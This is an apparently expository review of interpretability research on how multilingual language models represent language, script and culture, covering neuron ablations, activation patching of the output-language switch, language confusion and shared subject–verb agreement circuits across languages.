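Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because its Latin and Cyrillic alphabets correspond almost letter for letter, and its speakers use both, so a model has probably seen plenty of natural text in each. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the autoencoder features active at the end of Serbian sentences in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The averages for same-script pairs also include English.

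| Pair of sentences | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases, same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian paraphrases, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The overlap between the two versions of a sentence increased from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

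These results are compatible with the romanization results because the two studies counted different sets of features. Karne counted every active feature, including those for a sentence's meaning. LAPE would discard a feature for rivers, because it would be active in text about rivers in any language. A model could therefore share most of its features across scripts, while the few that mark a language are each active in only one script.

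The last two rows of the table suggest that some features respond to the language itself. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts have more in common than unrelated Serbian and English sentences, even though Serbian often shares an alphabet with English. But this gap narrows from about 0.17 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the largest, and Karne didn't ablate any features to see what they do.

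### Shuffled words and ablation

Language-specific units might also depend on grammar. To test this, Verma and colleagues randomly reordered the words in each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys most of the syntax, and then selected the units again. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap with the original units was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, including Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and those written in Cyrillic. The overlap was lower for the autoencoder features of several Latin-script languages.

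Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a shuffle that splits sentences at spaces would hardly change text in these languages. Korean and Russian do, so their high overlap is better evidence that the units don't depend much on word order.

The researchers then set neurons to zero and measured perplexity on 100 sentences per language. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its normal value after they zeroed either the neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling or an equal number of random neurons.

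| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, selected | Llama-3.2-1B, random | Llama-3-8B, selected | Llama-3-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.79 | 1.06 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
| Chinese | 1.22 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| French | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| English | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Removing the neurons that LAPE selected only before shuffling had much less effect, with multiples between 0.83 and 1.08. The neurons that LAPE still selected after shuffling therefore matter more, at least in Hindi and Chinese. In the larger model, removing these neurons did no harm in French or English.

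The romanization test suggests the opposite of the shuffling test. The researchers replaced the Hindi neurons' activations with their averages on English text. In Llama-3-8B, this multiplied perplexity by 7.74 for neurons selected only on Hindi in Devanagari, by 1.06 for neurons also selected on romanized Hindi, and by 0.99 for random neurons. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units that matter most are those unaffected by changes in surface form. That fits the shuffling test, but in this model the neurons tied to Devanagari mattered far more than those selected in both scripts.

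The perplexity figures have problems. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same replacement cut Hindi perplexity to 0.31 of its normal value, which the researchers attribute to the model switching to fluent English. That explanation works only if they scored text the model wrote, because a switch to English would make a fixed Hindi text harder to predict. The starting perplexities also seem far too high. Removing one set of neurons raised English perplexity by 272, or 11.6%, so it must have started at about 2,300, whereas Qwen2.5-7B scored about 7 on English text in Cui and colleagues' experiment. In Gemma-2-2B, removing random neurons multiplied perplexity by anything from 0.15 to 3.15, so this control isn't a reliable baseline for that model.

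The models' output is more convincing. When the researchers removed the neurons that survive shuffling, Gemma-2-2B wrote the Hindi word for malaria as "मलेria", half in Devanagari and half in Latin letters, and Llama-3.2-1B made the same kind of error. Neither model made such errors when the researchers removed random neurons or those sensitive to word order. The neurons that survive shuffling therefore seem to help keep a word in one script.

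### Changing the script of the output

Other components can switch the script while the language stays the same. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied Hindi and Arabic, which people often write in Latin letters online. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same sentence in both scripts and copied the activations of one attention head at a time from the native-script run into the romanized run. For each head, they measured how much the copied activations favored tokens that begin with a native-script character.

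For Hindi, copying five heads in the later layers at every token made the model answer romanized prompts in Devanagari 100% of the time, while copying five random heads never did. Copying the original five only at the first token worked 36% of the time. The same method turned Devanagari answers into romanized Hindi on 77% of prompts. Heads identified using Arabic also switched Russian between Latin letters and Cyrillic, so these heads aren't specific to one language or one script.

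Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues call the heads a gate, partly because copying the top three never changed the script while copying all five always did. But additive signals could produce the same jump, because the model always wrote its most likely token. Several small increases in the probability of a Devanagari token would not change the output until together they made that token the most likely one. With the ten most influential heads zeroed, the model still answered in the native script on 80% of native prompts, so other components must also contribute.

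### Languages that share an alphabet

If language components detected only alphabets, they couldn't distinguish Spanish from English. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to make Spanish or Hindi the default output language of LLaMA-3 8B, using a method they call Neural FOXP2. It has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder at each layer. Keep the features that are more active in Spanish than in English for prompts with the same meaning, and that also make Spanish tokens more likely when activated.
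2. Find the main directions in which these features change between English and Spanish, and choose a band of layers where the directions are strong and stable.
3. In those layers, push the selected features toward their Spanish values and subtract the pattern they normally show when the model defaults to English.

The researchers scored the start of the output by subtracting the total probability of English tokens from that of Spanish tokens. Normally the score was −0.52, so English was the default. Full steering toward Spanish raised it to 0.30. Asking for an answer in Spanish raised it only to −0.22, and editing random features raised it to −0.47. Steering toward Hindi raised the score by just 0.03, so the Hindi features don't simply make the model avoid English.

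The Spanish results count against the idea that the components respond only to alphabets, but the components could still be responding to tokens. Spanish and English have different common words, and Saha and colleagues chose features that raise the probability of Spanish tokens. They also tested how the features affect the output, not which properties of a text activate them. The Hindi results don't separate language from script, because the measurements excluded transliterated text. The abstract reports better performance on translation and other tasks, but the main table shows the overall task score falling by 0.01.

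The code-switching test by Deng and colleagues gives better evidence about what in the input the features respond to. The features responded less to the same French noun when it followed Spanish text, which a detector of individual tokens would not do. The test used only five basic sentences per language, and the features could still be adding up evidence from recent tokens. Even so, a running estimate of the language of recent words is much closer to a representation of language than a letter detector is.

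The overlaps between languages don't follow script exactly either. In a seven-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports a strong overlap between the LAPE neurons for Indonesian and Malay, which are closely related and share an alphabet, but also a moderate overlap between those for Vietnamese and Thai, which are unrelated and use different scripts. The researchers suggest that regional or historical ties could explain the overlap between Vietnamese and Thai.

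### Language or culture?

Subject matter is probably not the main explanation for most language-specific neurons. FLORES+ has the same content in every language, and Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons strongly selective for an academic subject. Culture is harder to separate from language, because texts about German customs are often in German.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate language from culture in four models. They first used LAPE to find neurons for English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian on Wikipedia. Then they applied the same entropy formula to MUREL, a collection they assembled from 69 datasets and grouped by culture. It includes proverbs, stories, slang and answers to surveys about values. Finally, they removed any culture neurons that LAPE had also assigned to that culture's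 language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

Zeroing all of a culture's neurons raised perplexity on held-out texts from that culture the most, and zeroing only the pure ones raised it the second most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons accounted for about 76.3% of the full set's effect. Perplexity on texts from other cultures hardly changed, and zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

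Namazifard and Galke conclude that much of a model's cultural information is separable from language, but at least some of their cultural texts are in the culture's own language, such as the German survey item "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). A neuron that responds to conversational German but rarely fires on Wikipedia would therefore be classified as a pure culture neuron, as would a German neuron that narrowly missed LAPE's cutoff on Wikipedia. Some of the difference between the culture and language sets may also be noise, since about a quarter of the selected units changed when Verma and colleagues only shuffled the words in their sentences.

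LAPE also returns the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, whatever the categories are. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* used it to pick out neurons for parts of speech, grammatical cases and genders as well. A neuron that fires equally often in every culture has the maximum entropy, so Namazifard and Galke's rule excludes it from the start. Yet they take the absence of neurons common to all six cultures as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific.

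*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) did find such neurons, using questions about cultural knowledge to select them. Masking the general culture neurons in six models significantly lowered scores on a cultural benchmark but had little effect on tests of general language understanding. These neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke found theirs mainly in the upper layers, where LAPE also finds most language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Namazifard and Galke's culture neurons may therefore have more to do with producing text in a particular language and style than with knowledge about a culture.

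### What a good control must hold fixed

A neuron for Hindi, a neuron for Devanagari and a neuron for India would all be active on ordinary Hindi text about India. To distinguish them, a test has to change the language, the script or the subject and keep the other two fixed. Marathi text about India, for example, changes only the language, because Marathi is also written in Devanagari.

| Text | Hindi neuron | Devanagari neuron | India neuron |
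|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari, about India | active | active | active |
| Hindi in Latin letters, about India | active | inactive | active |
| Marathi in Devanagari, about India | inactive | active | active |
| Hindi in Devanagari, about Norway | active | active | inactive |

Tokens are harder to control for, because changing the script changes nearly all of them and changing the language changes most. Researchers can compare activations on the same token in different contexts, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "return" in Go and other programming languages. Hindi and Marathi share many names and loanwords that would allow the same test.

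The neurons also need to stay fixed, so it would be cleaner to select them once, on native text, and then record how they respond to the altered text. Verma and colleagues selected them again after each change, which mixes changes in a neuron's behavior with changes in which neurons make the cutoff. The model must also be able to read the altered text, so Serbian is a better test than automatically romanized Japanese. For ablations, the random neurons used for comparison should come from the same layers as the selected ones and fire about as often, since removing rarely active neurons would do little harm in any language.

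## Where does a model decide which language to write in?

A component can respond to Hindi text without affecting whether the model writes in Hindi. When a user asks in English for a Hindi translation, the input contains little or no Hindi, so the model can't choose the output language just by detecting the language of the text so far. It has to determine both what the next word means and which language it comes from. The best evidence suggests that these happen at different depths in the network, and that choosing the language takes at least two steps.

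### English in the middle layers

Much of the interest in the three-stage account, in which shared middle layers sit between language-specific early and late ones, goes back to 2024. That year, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. The logit lens applies the final matrix, which produces the logits, to an earlier layer's residual stream to show what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

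*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what Wendler's team found in Llama-2. Representations in the middle layers tend to lie in a space dominated by English and shift toward the target language only in later layers. As an example, the paper uses a prompt with the sentence "Today is hot" and the start of its Japanese translation. The model ends up predicting the Japanese word for "hot", but the English word often comes up first in the middle layers. When Zhong's team checked Llama-2 13B themselves, the lens already showed the right meaning, in English, at layer 22 of 40.

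This is weaker evidence that the model works in English than it may seem. Suppose the middle layers represent heat with a vector that isn't specific to any language but is slightly closer to the output vector for the English word than to the one for the Japanese word. If the lens gives the two words logits of 10 and 8, the English word gets 88% of the probability and the Japanese word 12%. A small difference in closeness then looks like a strong preference for English. The lens also can't show whether later layers use the English reading.

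### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Attribution graphs give a more detailed view. To build one, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the residual stream just before an MLP block as input and predicts the block's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature active at one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one. The researchers then run a single prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the final logits. They keep only the largest contributions.

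Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes applying this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, when researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language. They led to a concept of largeness, which later features turned into a word in the language of the question. Of 27 features in the groups researchers labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

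The researchers tested the graphs by replacing one part of the computation at a time:

1. To change the operation, they suppressed the features for "antonym" and added features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. This took six times the features' normal activation, and the answer flipped at about four times in all three languages.
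2. To change the operand, they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
3. To change the language, they replaced the features in the first few layers that indicate which language the text is in. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These swaps show that the model represents the language separately from the meaning, but not that language is a gate. In the hypothetical example below, the concept of largeness adds 3 to the logits of "large" and its French equivalent "grand", and a French signal adds 3 to the logit of every French word.

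| Word | Added by the concept | Added by the French signal | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grand | 3 | 3 | 6 | 91% |
| large | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5% |
| petit | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |
| small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

In a purely additive model, replacing the French signal with an English one would make "large" the highest-scoring word, and replacing the concept would make "petit" score highest, so the model would pass both kinds of swap test. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent a particular word in a particular language, such as "big" in Chinese. These could be the outputs of gates, but showing this would require the same full set of logit measurements as the toy gate. The graphs can't settle the question either, because a gate that worked by changing attention patterns would not appear in them. The antonym features seem to act on the concept of largeness by changing attention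 patterns.

The researchers conclude that English is the default output of this circuit's otherwise multilingual representation. The shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features specific to their own words. The features for an English quotation mark have little direct effect on the features for "large". Instead, they inhibit features that would suppress the English word.

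Sharing also seems to increase with model size. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. To measure this, Anthropic took paragraphs and their translations and counted the features that were active anywhere in both versions. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle.

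In an informal update in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap in features between languages also grows with the length of the text. To check whether this was only because features unrelated to meaning accumulate in longer passages, they compared single sentences from matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first, whereas among unrelated sentences the first shared more. This is what we would expect if the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads.

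### Models trained with little or no English

If the shared middle stage exists only because most of the training data is English, it should weaken as the share of English falls. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters each, English made up between 20% and 90% of the training data, and the other languages split the rest evenly. They trained another model without any English. They trained the tokenizers on equal amounts of each language so that differences between the models would reflect the training data.

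They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on each model and scored every feature with the entropy that LAPE uses, divided by its maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1. A feature equally active in French and German and in no other language scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43. They averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features active more often.

The average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again toward the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. The shape was the same for every mixture of languages. The model without English had it too, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage therefore doesn't require English, or any dominant language. It may require a certain depth, since the pattern was absent from a set of four-layer models trained on simple stories.

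The counting method could bias these scores. One version uses only the 100 text samples that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature that is slightly stronger in French may look exclusively French. Another version counts a feature as active in a 16-token sample if it fires on any token. A feature that fires on 20% of French tokens and 5% of English ones would then be active in about 97% of French samples and 56% of English ones, so it would look much less selective than it is. But the two biases work in opposite directions, and both versions gave similar curves.

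English affects what the languages share. As its proportion of the training data increased, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89%. The shared space seems to be biased toward English but not to exist because of it. That bias would explain why the logit lens shows English in the middle layers of Llama-2.

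A few features in the late layers are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. Their activity can be predicted linearly from features in early layers and from the tokens themselves, so they appear to read out a language signal present from the start. Dominant languages have fewer such features, which again fits the idea that English is a default that needs little explicit marking. Tang and colleagues likewise found the fewest language-specific neurons for English.

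To test whether these features control the output, Harrasse's team set one language's features to zero and added another's, using activations from a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens. Getting the correct word usually required changing other features too, or searching for the right intervention strength. The late features are therefore part of the mechanism, but apparently not all of it.

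### Patching one vector at a time

None of this shows at which layer the language becomes fixed. Qian and Scherrer (2026) investigated this in *Language Defaults Before Content* by moving internal states between translation runs. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi into English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri into Chinese. The meaning is the same in both runs, so any differences come from the languages and from how well the model handles them.

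Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers and had no further training to follow instructions. Each prompt gave five sample translations, then the new sentence, then the name of the target language and a colon. The experiment had three steps:

1. They ran the model on the prompt that it handles well and saved the residual stream at the final colon, layer by layer.
2. They ran it on the prompt that it handles badly and changed the stream at the final colon, in one layer only, using what they had saved.
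3. They let the model write its translation. They made the change only while it was choosing the first token, so any lasting effect had to follow from that single edit.

A successful edit could have supplied the meaning of the sentence, the output language or both. The experiment used four kinds of donor to tell these possibilities apart.

| Donor | What they put into the failing run | What it can supply |
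|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the successful run on the same sentence | The language and the right content |
| Shuffled | The state from a successful run on another sentence | The language and the wrong content |
| Mean | The average state over all successful runs, rescaled to normal length | The language and no particular content |
| Difference | The average successful state minus the average failing state, added to the existing state | A shift in language that keeps the original content |

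They first examined six pairs of runs in which the successful run translates into English and the failing run into another language. They scored the output against the correct English translation using chrF++, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Before layer 15, every donor changed the score by less than 2 points, but after that the gains rose abruptly.

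| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The outputs switched to English in 68 to 94% of cases, depending on the pair, whether or not the donor came from the right sentence. Adding a single fixed vector was enough to cause the switch.

Content started to transfer one layer later. Qian and Scherrer tested this with seven pairs in which both runs translate into the same language, so the output language could not switch. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation slightly, by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made it worse, as expected if it carries the meaning of the wrong sentence.

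The same thing happened on Belebele, the reading test with four answers per question. They patched from a language in which the model had answered correctly into one in which it had answered wrongly. With the matched donor, accuracy jumped from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The jump is so large partly because the state at the end of the prompt needs to contain only the letter of the right answer, not an understanding of the passage.

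A further test supports the order of the two steps. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder to remove each matched donor's sentence-specific features, leaving those active in nearly all the sentences for that pair. This made the donor 4.6 points more effective at producing good English at layer 16, but 3.6 points less effective at layer 17 and 18.5 points less effective at layer 28. The sentence-specific features therefore did not help at the layer where the language switched, but became important right afterward.

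### English first, other languages later

When the successful run translated into a language other than English, the switch usually came much later, at layers 22 to 24, and often failed. At best, 44% of outputs that should have been in Khmer switched to Chinese, and 42% switched to Hindi. Only 12% switched from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

The logit lens shows a similar order without patching. When Gemma translates from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words is 1% at layer 16, peaks at 47% at layer 22 and falls to 3% by layer 33. When it translates into Russian, Cyrillic tokens have at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. In both cases, the target language becomes dominant only in the last third of the model.

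Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal at layer 16 as an English default that later layers replace with the actual target. The lens results fit this, but the patching results imply that the states at layer 16 already differ between runs that should end in English and runs that should not, because copying an identical default from one run to another would change nothing. Perhaps the state at layer 16 marks whether the output should be English, and later layers select the language if it should not. That would fit the neurons in GPT-2 that were active on all non-English text. The signal may not be specific to English, however, since Qian and Scherrer group other well-resourced languages in Latin script with English.

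The layer numbers don't necessarily show where the model computes the language. The name of the target language comes right before the colon, where attention heads in any layer can read it. A donor inserted at layer 10 may have no effect because heads in later layers bring in the original language name again. Layer 16 would then be the point by which most of this information has arrived. Qian and Scherrer similarly say in their limitations that their curves show what information the state at one position can supply, not where the model produced it.

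They repeated the experiment with two other models.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content starts to transfer | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific non-English target | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the switch (chrF++) | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled when content transfers (chrF++) | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

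The order was the same in all three models, though the first two steps are only one layer apart. They are least distinct in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a small but statistically significant advantage at layer 13. The first switch and the specific target are 8 to 11 layers apart, so the evidence for two separate language steps is stronger than the evidence that language comes before content.

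The choice of sentences may make the switch look easier than it normally is. The model handles every failing run badly, so the signal for the target language in those runs may be unusually weak. With Kashmiri, which Gemma can hardly write, almost any donor changed the language.

### Is there a language switch?

The vector that turns Gemma's output into English at layer 16 is the best candidate so far for a language switch. Qian and Scherrer tested whether it corresponds to a few interpretable features by trying to rebuild it from the directions of the 50 most relevant features in a sparse autoencoder. These accounted for 80% of the vector at layer 13 and 76% at layer 17, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, the layers where the vector has its effect. Using 100 features raised the figure at layer 15 only to 54%.

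They also tried to cause the switch directly by removing features for the original language, adding features for English, or doing both. Even at four times the normal strength, these changes produced only 0 to 5% English output, compared with 76 to 97% for the matched, mean and difference donors.

At layers 24 and 25, by contrast, 50 features accounted for 91 to 95% of the difference between Norwegian and Swedish, or between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing them had no clear effect on the language of the output. The features may not be the problem, because even copying the entire state changed the language in only 6 or 7% of cases, compared with up to 3% without patching.

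So researchers can find a clear language feature at a position where it doesn't control anything, and a vector that does control the language may not match any clear features. The second point is less certain because it depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. For Gemma, the reconstruction was 90 to 96% accurate, but for Qwen it was only 45 to 73%. Changing features also failed to switch the language in Qwen, but this is weak evidence because the reconstruction was so poor. Llama's autoencoder was so inaccurate that Qian and Scherrer didn't run the test.

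The closely related languages may also have resisted patching because the edit affects only the choice of the first token. If that token becomes an English word, more English is likely to follow because the text so far is in English. Swedish and Norwegian share many words, so the first token may be the same in either language. The model can then attend to the language name in the prompt again and continue in Norwegian.

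Single neurons don't seem to act as a language switch either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the antonym task on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with six words in nine languages, tracing contributions through neurons instead of transcoder features. It finds hundreds of neurons whose contribution to the answer closely tracks the language of the prompt, but only tens that track the word or the kind of property involved, such as temperature. The language neurons occur at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers, and none of them controls the output language by itself. Some may not represent the language at all, because the six prompts in each language use the same wording, so a neuron that responds to the French word for "opposite" would be counted as a French neuron.

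If a switch exists in these models, then, it is probably spread over many neurons. Zhong's team looked for it in the residual stream, which in Llama-2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, or dimensions, at each token. To find the dimensions that matter for Japanese, they averaged the stream over 50 Japanese sentences at a middle layer and at the last layer, then picked the 400 dimensions where the two averages differed most. In a second version, they compared the last-layer averages for Japanese sentences with those for their English translations.

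They then gave the model English sentences to translate without naming a target language, as Kojima and colleagues had done when they forced neurons on. At one middle layer, they replaced the values of the 400 dimensions with their average last-layer values for the desired language, multiplied by a constant, and left the other dimensions unchanged. The table shows averages over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. BLEU is calculated only on outputs in the desired language.

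| Method | Llama-2 7B, right language | Llama-2 7B, BLEU | Llama-2 13B, right language | Llama-2 13B, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues' neurons | 60.8% | 12.5 | 47.4% | 12.2 |
| Tang and colleagues' neurons | 72.3% | 21.8 | 63.7% | 22.4 |
| 400 dimensions | 91.1% | 18.3 | 96.9% | 16.7 |

The dimensions controlled the language more reliably than either set of neurons, but produced worse translations than Tang and colleagues' neurons. Stronger interventions tended to lower BLEU, so the dimensions probably also carry some of the meaning. The method was less reliable in Aya 23, a model built to be multilingual, where it produced the right language only 56% of the time, or 62% with the second way of choosing dimensions.

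Zhong and colleagues call these dimensions sparse, but 400 is almost 10% of the total in the 7-billion-parameter model. Fewer may be enough, because a score that combines language and translation quality was still 86% as high with 50 dimensions as with 400.

The dimensions are also not specific to one language. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39, but the French and Japanese sets share 88, the French and Spanish sets 152, and the Chinese and Japanese sets 193. The first way of choosing them never compares languages, so it can select dimensions that change between the middle and last layers whatever the text is. The second way, which does compare languages, works about as well in Llama-2, which makes this less of a problem. The model seems to set the language through the pattern of values across many shared dimensions, not through separate dimensions for each language.

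This is compatible with Qian and Scherrer's failure to find sparse features for the switch to English, because a vector can be large in a few hundred dimensions without aligning with a few features of an autoencoder. The experiments also used different models, and Zhong's team overwrote values, whereas Qian and Scherrer's difference donor added to them.

These results also don't show whether the language signal is a gate or an additive signal, because nearly all of them record which words the model wrote or ranked highest. Additive signals could produce the same sudden switches in those words, as with the attention heads that change the script of Hindi.

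### When the model answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes write in the wrong language without any intervention, which researchers call language confusion. *OLA* (2026) recounts that Marchisio and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can ignore an explicit instruction such as "Respond in Hindi" and can answer a Hindi question in another language. The mistake may affect the whole response, a sentence or a single word.

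The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages. Its monolingual prompts are in the same language as the expected answer, and its cross-lingual prompts ask in English for an answer in another language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the benchmark's line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. This measure is strict for long answers. If each line independently has a 95% chance of being in the right language, a ten-line answer passes only about 60% of the time.

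Language confusion looks like a failure to select the language, because a model can answer correctly even when it doesn't keep to the intended one. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-32B often does this. The confusion is worst when the prompt mixes languages, especially when one of them is English. Some of this evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which a model can pick the right letter without writing anything in the target language. The MMLU results therefore show that the model understood the question, but not that it could have written a good answer in that language.

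A model can also answer in the wrong language when no instruction names one. *OLA* studies prompts that mix languages and leave the model to infer the answer's language from context. A small push toward one language should matter most here, just as forcing German neurons on had its largest effect when the prompt left the language open.

Because a model writes one token at a time, it can choose the wrong language at any point in an answer. *TLPO* (2026) focuses on the confusion point, the first token in a language other than the target. Its training method skips responses without any confusion and, in the rest, adjusts the model using only the most probable candidates for that one token. This makes sense if a single wrong choice can shift the rest of the answer into another language, as the first English word seems to do in Qian and Scherrer's experiment.

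The two language steps suggest how such a mistake could happen. If English builds up in the middle layers and the target language overtakes it only near the end, a weak target-language signal in the late layers would leave English as the most likely output. Two other findings fit this explanation. According to the interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), Nie and colleagues reduced language confusion in 2025 by examining the late layers and then changing the activations of selected neurons. When Harrasse's team trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the late layers, where they raised the probability of words in that language.

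But a model may also fall back on English because it can't produce the right word in the target language, in which case a stronger language signal would only make it write bad Arabic. Researchers could use patching to distinguish this from a failure to select the language. They could take an Arabic answer that switches to English partway through and, at the point where it switches, add a late-layer signal for Arabic from unrelated text. If the model then continued in Arabic with the same meaning, it was able to produce the words and had failed only to select the language.

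## Does each language have its own circuit for grammar?

Grammar is a good test of how much of a model's circuitry languages share, because a rule can be prominent in one language and absent from another. The most studied case is subject–verb agreement, in which the form of a verb depends on its subject.

| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
| you (one person) | speak | hablas | talar |
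| he or she | speaks | habla | talar |
| they | speak | hablan | talar |

A model with a separate grammar circuit for each language would use different components for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. If it had a single agreement circuit instead, it would use the same components for both languages and wouldn't need them for Swedish, where verbs don't change to match their subjects.

### One number signal for English and Spanish

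*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) applied activation patching to Gemma 2B in English and Spanish, using pairs of sentences whose subjects differ only in number. The same attention head, in layer 13, had the largest effect in both languages. Its output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Neurons in later MLP blocks respond to this direction. One promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "was" when it is negative.

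The researchers then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences. The model switched to plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting the direction made it use singular verbs after plural subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention weakened the model's preference for the correct verb but reversed it only for plural subjects.

English and Spanish share fewer of the components that turn this signal into a verb. The MLP block in layer 17 contributes much more in Spanish than in English and contains neurons specific to non-English text. The model still wouldn't need a gate to choose the right verb, because a plural signal and a Spanish signal could add together, as in the earlier example with "grand".

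In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied past-tense verb endings, which English has and Chinese lacks. They gave Qwen2-0.5B prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which calls for "walked" in English but an unchanged verb in Chinese. The attention heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. Ablating the MLP blocks in the last few layers cut the model's accuracy at choosing the English past tense over the present from 97% to 47%, close to chance. The same ablation reduced the share of prompts on which the correct word was the model's top prediction from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. The late blocks were therefore necessary only in English, apparently because only English needed the ending.

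### Patching every head in 29 languages

Comparing only two languages can't show whether a circuit depends more on the language or on the grammatical rule. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages in six models from five model families. Twenty-four of the languages conjugate, meaning the verb changes with the subject. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not in the forms tested, and English does so only in the third person singular.

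Each prompt names a verb and a subject and asks for the present-tense form. A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ only in the subject and the verb form it requires. In Spanish, for example, the clean prompt might end in "tú" ("you"), which requires "comes" ("eat"), and the corrupted prompt in "yo" ("I"), which requires "como". The researchers ran the model on the corrupted prompt but replaced one head's output with its output from the clean run. They measured the effect using the contrast, which is the logit of the clean form minus the logit of the corrupted form:

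minimal-pair recovery = (patched contrast − corrupted contrast) / (clean contrast − corrupted contrast)

Suppose the contrast is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises it to 1. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this head restores half of the difference. The score is 0 if patching a head has no effect, and negative if it pushes the model toward the wrong form.

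Gidi and colleagues calculated this score for every head, averaging over 50 prompts per contrast in each direction. They tested four contrasts: I/you, I/he, we/they and he/they. The scores gave them a map of the important heads in each language. They then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model, ignoring the signs of the scores.

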